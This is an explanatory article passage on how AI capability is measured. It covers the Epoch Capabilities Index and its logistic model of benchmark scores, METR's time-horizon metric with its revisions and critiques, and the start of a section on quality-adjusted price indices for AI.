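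A new benchmark sometimes does reflect progress, since researchers may create one when models first become able to attempt a task. An index that follows only old tasks misses this progress, as the AlexNet index misses what AlexNet itself achieved. But researchers also create benchmarks to replace saturated ones, to correct flaws or to study a narrow problem that no one else takes up. About half of the 3,765 language and vision benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined had results from fewer than three different dates. Counting all new benchmarks equally gives these benchmarks as much weight as the first test of an important ability.

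### Activity as a weight

Activity weights are appealing because a record that hundreds of researchers have tried to beat means more than one on a test with only two results. They resemble the spending weights in a price index, but they measure attention instead of value, and researchers may choose a dataset because it is cheap to run or because reviewers expect it. Attention is also very concentrated. On Papers With Code, the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%.

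*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that old datasets in its field, which studies data about networks, were gaining users despite their known problems. Activity weights would give new records on these datasets more influence. The paper also warns that a leaderboard may combine results from different test procedures. If an easier procedure produces a false record, an index that follows the best result counts it as a gain and then misses real improvements until they exceed it.

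Douglas and Verstyuk intended others to continue the index, but Papers With Code disappeared in mid-2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that the site's historical benchmark tables are not fully recoverable. In May 2026, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face launched a new site under the same name. It held about 3,000 evaluations after a week, according to Niels (2026) in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. Extending the index would therefore require splicing two collections with different coverage, and older benchmarks that appear only on the second site could be mistaken for newly created ones.

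## The Epoch Capabilities Index: placing models and benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates these values together, choosing the ones that best explain all the available scores.

### The equation and its origin

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m,b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

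C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

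| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability. A steep slope usually means that a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so a model that can do one of them needs to be only slightly more capable to do most of them.

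The equation comes from item response theory, which psychologists and educators developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In the theory, each student has an ability, each question (or "item") has a difficulty, and the logistic curve gives the probability of a correct answer. Chess ratings use the same equation without the slope, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

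The ECI applies the equation to whole benchmarks instead of single questions because many developers publish only average scores. This makes far more data usable, but Epoch AI acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### Comparing models that share no test

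Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. A third model, released between them, took both. For now, both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Middle model | 80% | 25% |
| New model | – | 75% |

A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so on the easy test the middle model's odds of a correct answer are four times the old model's even odds. On the hard test, the odds are 1 to 3 for the middle model and 3 to 1 for the new one, a ninefold difference. The new model's odds are therefore 4 × 9 = 36 times the old model's on either test. The new model should score 97% on the easy test, and the old model should score 8% on the hard one.

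The index uses the natural logarithms of these ratios. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the old model's capability is also 0 and the middle model's is ln 4, or 1.39. The hard test's difficulty is then 2.48, and the new model's capability is ln 36, or 3.58.

This comparison depends on the middle model. If it had trained on questions like those in the easy test and scored 85% instead of 80%, the estimated ratio between the new and old models would be 51 instead of 36, even though neither had changed. With many models linking the tests, such errors partly average out.

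The slopes matter just as much. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the gap between the middle and new models would be 1.10 instead of 2.20, and the new model's capability would be 2.48. We can't tell from the four scores in the table which slope is right. We could if a second model had taken both tests, because dividing the two models' gap in log-odds on one test by their gap on the other would give the ratio of the slopes.

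### Fixing the origin and the unit

Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty in the example would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because only the differences between them matter. Multiplying them all by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 would also leave the scores unchanged. The data therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is, so the compiler has to choose both.

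In its Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025, which Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote, Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. It then adjusted all the other values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting had 2.65.

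The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, with a medium reasoning setting, at 150, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 points in the public index. Ratios between scores are meaningless, as with degrees Celsius, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the sizes of gaps can be compared, and that comparison is valid only if the equation is right.

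### A multilateral index

When all slopes equal 1, the equation can be rearranged as

ln[score / (1 − score)] = C_m − D_b

This has the same form as the time-product-dummy regression for prices, with models in place of periods and benchmarks in place of products. A model's capability corresponds to a period's price level, and the negative of a benchmark's difficulty corresponds to a product's usual price.

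The ECI is a multilateral index. Within one set of estimates it has no chain drift, because the gap from an old model to a new one always equals the gap from the old model to an intermediate one plus the gap from the intermediate model to the new one. A benchmark that has been run on only one model adds practically no information to the index.

The resemblance is not complete, because the ECI's slopes let some benchmarks respond more strongly to capability than others, and its weights don't come from spending. A benchmark has the most influence on the estimates for models that score near the middle of its range, especially if its slope is steep. A rise from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, but it counts as only one point in a fit to the scores themselves. This sensibly reduces the influence of saturated benchmarks, but it also means that a benchmark's weight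 doesn't depend on how useful its tasks are.

As with other multilateral indices, new data can change the ECI's old figures. The table compares scores that Epoch AI published in late 2025 with those it published on September 1, 2026.

| Model | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.4 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.0 | 139.7 |
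| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |

Most of these revisions are about a point, but Kimi K2 gained almost six. It went from three points below DeepSeek-R1 to one point above, and its old score lies outside its new 90% interval of 137.4 to 142.4. A score can change because of new results for that model, new results for other models and benchmarks, or a change in method, so citations of ECI scores should include the date.

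Some pairs of benchmarks in the late 2025 data also have few models in common. Only five models had scores on both GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. All five scored at least 82% on the school problems and at most 7% on the competition problems. No model had scores on both GSM8K and the much harder FrontierMath. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2025 one therefore relies on other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

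### Tests of the method

The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, including FrontierMath and the science test GPQA Diamond, and collected the other scores from outside sources. It left out models with three or fewer scores.

The equation explained 86% of the variation in scores, but the data range from weak models of 2023 to GPT-5, and almost any sensible measure would tell those apart. For a harder test, Epoch AI compared its capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which were not used to produce them. Time horizons measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 62%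 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Part of the agreement arises because capability and time horizons both rise over time, but scores on the individual benchmarks rise too, and most of them explained less of the variation.

Epoch AI then changed the data and assumptions to see how much the estimated speed of frontier progress depended on them. The speeds are in the paper's units, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

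| Data used | Capability gain per year |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, models from 2023 onward | 0.55 (0.45–0.67) |
| 100 random selections of benchmarks | 0.54 (0.43–0.64) |
| Earlier models included | 0.42 (0.37–0.46) |

Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed little. Requiring fewer scores per model also gave similar results, with a few more outliers. The starting date mattered much more than any of these choices. Epoch AI has little data from before 2023 and considers the earlier estimates unreliable.

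Epoch AI also checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for particular benchmarks. It estimated capabilities twice, once using benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published results and once using benchmarks on which none had. Scores from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so this isn't clear evidence of gaming. It isn't strong evidence against gaming either, because publishing a result is a poor indicator of whether a developer trained for that benchmark.

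In the last set of tests, Epoch AI measured how soon the index would reveal a sudden acceleration. It simulated several years of model releases in which capability began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old rate. Each simulated model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated capabilities from these scores, fitted two straight lines to the frontier models' estimated capabilities, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later line was sufficiently steeper.

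With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Larger accelerations were not much easier to detect. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up than when all of them did.

However, in simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method always caught it, only about 23% of its detections would be real. Epoch AI therefore recommends treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. The simulations were also favorable to the method, because they gave every model a single capability and every benchmark a single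 difficulty, as the index assumes.

### The Bayesian version and recent scores

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry published a Bayesian version of the index. The equation for the expected score is the same, but the result for each model is now a range of plausible capabilities with a probability for each, and the published score is the mean. Epoch AI describes how the actual scores vary around the expected score μ:

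standard deviation = 2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here σ_b measures how noisy benchmark b is. If σ_b is 0.1, actual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points when it is 90% and 2 points when it is 99%. The older version assumed the same amount of noise in every benchmark. The new one estimates each benchmark's noise from the data, so noisier benchmarks have less influence.

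The Bayesian version fixes the origin and unit by requiring the difficulties to add up to 0 and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then converts every plausible set of values to the public scale, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150. Their scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Models far from both tend to have wide intervals. In the September 2026 data, which still used the older version, GPT-5.1 had a 90% interval about 2 points wide, while the interval for Cerebras-GPT-13B, a weak model from 2023, ran from 68 to 91.

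The errors in two models' scores may be related, so their separate intervals are not enough to decide which model is better. For example, if a shared benchmark is harder than estimated, both scores are too low. The Bayesian version lets anyone compare the two models within each plausible set of values and count how often one scores higher.

The requirements for including a model have also become stricter, from four scores of any size to at least four between 10% and 90% after normalization. The number of benchmarks has changed little, from 39 in late 2025 to 41 in Epoch AI's June 2026 documentation page, *Overview*.

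In mid-September 2026, before the change of method, Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 161.1 two weeks earlier, so a one-point gap between new models may not last.

### One number for many skills

The most obvious objection to the index is that a single number hides differences between skills, such as when a model is good at programming but bad at interpreting pictures. Epoch AI's main defense is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch AI also cautions that correlations are higher when the models come from different years, because newer models are better at almost everything.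 High correlations over several years therefore don't mean that a single number can describe the differences between leading models at any one time.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation in scores. The first combination gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave high weight to office work and computer use, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest math problems. The five lowest-scoring models on it were all from OpenAI and the five highest were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

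One dimension may explain so much because models have a general ability that improves everything at once, or because developers work on many unrelated skills at once since customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But in the second case, the index would partly measure how broadly developers invest, and it would become less informative if they began to specialize. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced math.

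Epoch AI addresses this objection in practice with separate indices for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. They use the same scale as the general index, so a math score of 170 means a model does as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 170. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in math but 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, although its general score was two points below Astra's. The domain indices use less data than the general index, and a model can qualify with only two suitable benchmarks in a domain.

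A single scale works even worse for comparing models with people. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both. In August 2026, independent researchers therefore extended the index to four skills. Each model and each group of people has an ability score for each skill, and each benchmark has four weights that describe how much it depends on each one. The researchers named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps), and "legacy QA" (mainly old question-answering tests).

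This version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-skill version. Part of the improvement probably comes from including people, whom the single scale fits especially badly. The best models were ahead of every human group in science, including committees of experts, but behind the experts in fluid intelligence.

Four skills describe the differences between models better than one, but the data are not yet good enough to measure all four reliably. The additional skills require much more data, and the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of skills, so the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six,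 and the runs gave different results on whether the best models had passed average people in fluid intelligence. Legacy QA may not be a separate skill, since nobody had run its most typical tests on frontier models.

### Are equal gaps really equal?

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in the index from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that this equality comes from the equation, not the data. On the logistic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 73% reflects about as large a gain in capability as one from 88% to 95%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times as large as the second. Epoch AI tried such a line in its Rosetta Stone paper, and it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

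The choice between these two curves may not matter much in practice. A model that scores near the ceiling of one benchmark usually scores in the middle of another's range, where the logistic curve is almost straight, and the critics accept that the overall trend would look similar. A more serious problem is the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. If every benchmark could have its own shape, the data would show which of two models was better but not by how much.

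In the Rosetta Stone paper, the index rises by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many users found the second improvement less impressive. Epoch AI suggests that each step felt smaller because OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its estimate for GPT-3 may be poor because of sparse data. Both explanations are plausible, but the scale itself could also be wrong, and benchmark scores alone can't rule this out.

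A partial solution is to translate ECI scores into something concrete, such as the expected score on a particular benchmark. This avoids having to decide whether equal gaps in ECI are equally important. Epoch AI does not claim that economic value or other things people care about rise in proportion to the index.

### Which tests and models are included

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The last two criteria tie the index to current models, because researchers design and use tests that can distinguish between the models of their time. Many recent benchmarks involve math, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers have worked hardest to improve. As these benchmarks enter the index, its measure of "general capability" shifts toward what the newest models do best. This may be one reason the index has risen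 faster since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

Epoch AI's test with random selections of benchmarks doesn't answer this criticism, because a random selection from a collection that leans toward math and programming will usually lean the same way. The slopes can correct for newer tests that separate models more sharply, but not for newer tests that measure a different mix of skills. A better check would be to run many old and new models on unusual tasks that developers had no reason to train for, though it is hard to know what developers have trained on.

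The available scores are also uneven in quality. Some come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. Outside sources may still use different prompts, software tools or amounts of compute for different models. Epoch AI notes that developers of open-weight models seem to train them more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index may understate how far these models trail the best closed ones. Specialized models can get low scores even if they are excellent in their field, and the index does not measure price or speed.

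When nearly all models score close to 0% on a new benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard, and Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for such benchmarks tend to be too high. A model that gets almost everything right is similarly difficult to place on the scale. The Bayesian version of the index requires four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that saturated nearly every benchmark would not receive an index score until researchers had produced harder ones.

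## METR's time horizon: measuring capability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by contrast, has an arbitrary unit because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores.

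The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

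Because the time humans take on a task doesn't depend on AI models, METR can estimate each model's horizon separately. Unlike in the ECI, adding a new model can't change the scores of old ones. But human time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a common currency for very different tasks, but points out that AI struggles with some spatial reasoning that is simple for people and quickly does some work that would take people extremely long.

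### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Convert data to another format after inferring the rules from examples |
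| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a training program faster without changing what it does |

METR paid professionals with about five years of experience to do most of the HCAST tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times. The RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours because that was the time limit. An AI agent succeeds on one if it matches the average score of people who worked for about that long.

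Each agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is almost the ECI's equation, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty, except that the slope varies by model instead of by benchmark. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

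Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so the 50% point lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. That is √(15 × 960) = 120 minutes, a horizon of two hours. The odds fall 16-fold while the length rises 64-fold, so β is ln 16 / ln 64, or 2/3. The 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 120 × (1/4)^1.5 = 15 minutes

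which matches the first observation. With real data the points never fit a curve exactly, so METR chooses the h and β that make all the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on both the variety of tasks a model can do and how reliably it does them.

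### The result of March 2025

METR first published its results in March 2025. The 50% horizon had risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. In a later revision of the paper, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate.

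Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this growth rate than in any single model's horizon. If their tasks happened to be easier for AI than other tasks that take humans as long, every model's measured horizon would be longer, but the growth rate would change little.

Some critics suspect that the method itself produces the smooth trend. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, with a logistic curve, a new model needs to solve only one more task to continue the exponential trend, and that METR mostly adds models it expects to push the frontier. But the curve can't create the trend by itself, because the fitting procedure never uses release dates (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The criticism is stronger for the newest point on the chart, which can depend on a handful of long tasks.

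### Version 1.1 as a change of basket

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its original task collection into Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53 others, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes most of the changes in scores to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

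It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old version, using their results on the new tasks.

| 50% horizon in minutes | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

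From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose 54-fold in the old version and 91-fold in the new one. The new version shortens the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two rates are based on slightly different sets of models, but most of the change comes from the new version's lower scores for older models and higher scores for newer ones.

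METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A price index takes its basket from records of what people buy, but METR has no similar record of the work its tasks are supposed to represent, so neither growth rate is clearly the right one.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the two versions share their earliest data because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. A statistical agency might instead link the two series through a product found in both baskets. Linking through GPT-4 would have lowered the early horizons by at least a third and made long-run growth slightly faster. That adjustment would be hard to justify, though, because the earliest models' scores depend mainly on the very short SWAA tasks, and all the added tasks came from HCAST.

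### When models outrun the tasks

The larger task collection made the estimates for the best models more precise, but only for a short time. In version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5's upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). No task in the collection takes people longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task.

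With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve, and therefore on much shorter tasks. Suppose two models each complete 80% of two-hour tasks, but one is better at 15-minute tasks:

| Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 2-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 94.1% (odds of 16 to 1) | 80% (4 to 1) | 16 hours |
| 98.5% (odds of 64 to 1) | 80% (4 to 1) | 5.7 hours |

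The better model gets the shorter horizon, because its curve is steeper and reaches 50% sooner. This also happens in METR's data. In a note from March 2026, METR (2026) counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable changes lowered it too:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
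| Same slope for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

The version with a common slope was also the best of those tested at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12. The correction for errors in human times is much less certain, and METR can't rule out a correction of zero. The figure for private tasks is lower almost entirely because it excludes the RE-Bench tasks, which are all public and on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. All of these figures lie within the published interval, which mostly reflects uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the collection.

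Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's task collection can measure in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right that the 80% horizon can remain measurable for longer, since for Claude Opus 4.6 it was only a little over an hour. The two horizons can also show different amounts of progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and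 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models'.

METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon for recent models, and that errors in human task times tend to make it too short. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR has responded mainly by finding longer, messier tasks. In April 2026, it reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed programming tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. In November, it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the point that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

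The November assessment keeps the time horizon but adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did much worse when they had to use judgment. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

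Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure more capable models, but how long those tasks take people is less certain. In version 1.1, people had been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If the longest new tasks also rely on estimates, a horizon of many days will partly reflect how long researchers think the tasks would take people.

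### Whose hours?

The paid professionals were new to the tasks, which makes them slower than people who do similar work every day. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81 to produce equally good solutions. AI agents did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times, but worse than would be expected from the maintainers' times.

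METR accepts this and says that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A company with experienced staff would therefore have to use a much shorter horizon to estimate which of their tasks a model could take over.

METR also makes tasks look shorter than they are by leaving out failed human attempts, which are common on long tasks. When it calculated a time horizon for its human participants the same way as for models, the result was about 1.5 hours, although they were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up quickly and move on to tasks they could finish.

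Nathan Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. This matters more for the horizons than for their growth. If everyone in the sample took twice as long as the average professional, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by varying the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

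Errors that vary with task length could still distort the trend. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this adds five minutes to every task, a 5-minute task counts as 10 minutes and a 5-hour task as 5 hours and 5 minutes, so a true 60-fold difference in length appears as about 30-fold. Growth would also look too slow if METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did with the available data.

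Nguyen and Fithian compared human time with difficulty for AI more directly, estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

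This changes the horizons of several models from around GPT-4o's time, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% intervals, but it barely changes the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into hours, and after rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better measure of relative capability than of the number of hours of human work a model can replace. Difficulty also may not keep rising with length at the same rate for tasks longer than those tested so far.

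### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

Most jobs include work that a program can't grade. Kwa and colleagues list other ways their tasks are easier than real work: agents don't have to deal with other agents, rarely have to limit the resources they use, can usually recover from a mistake, and work in an environment that changes only when they act. Witkin thinks the tasks are so unrealistic that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

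As part of its reply, METR scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports METR's estimate of the trend more than its estimate of the level, and only for tasks as modestly messy as those in the collection. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Evidence from real work points the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that METR's horizons overstate what AI can do inside companies.

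Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found exponential growth in other domains too, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. So a model with a ten-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of less than six minutes in another field. METR therefore presents its main figure as a measure for software and research tasks, and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

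Even two collections of software tasks can give different growth rates. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 on their own tasks, but about 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. This may be partly because the human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for engineers who already know the software. Such estimates may be especially low for easy problems, which would understate the early models' horizons and overstate growth.

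In some domains, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still estimate the difficulty of such tasks from the models' own results, as the ECI does, but they cannot then express capability in hours.

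## The price of AI at constant quality

A capability score can also measure quality in a price index for AI. Developers mostly sell model access by the token, and buyers get more for their money when a model's price falls or when a better model arrives at the same price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A matched-model index, which compares each model's price with its own earlier price, records such cuts but misses the arrival of a better model, because a new model has no earlier price.

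Suppose that in month 0, model A costs $1 per million tokens and has a capability of 0, while model B costs $4 and has a capability of 1. In month 1, model C goes on sale for $1 with a capability of 1, and the prices of A and B stay the same.

| Method | What it compares | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | A and B with their own earlier prices | 0% |
| Hedonic regression | All models on sale, at constant capability | −33% |
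| Cheapest model with a capability of at least 1 | C with B | −75% |

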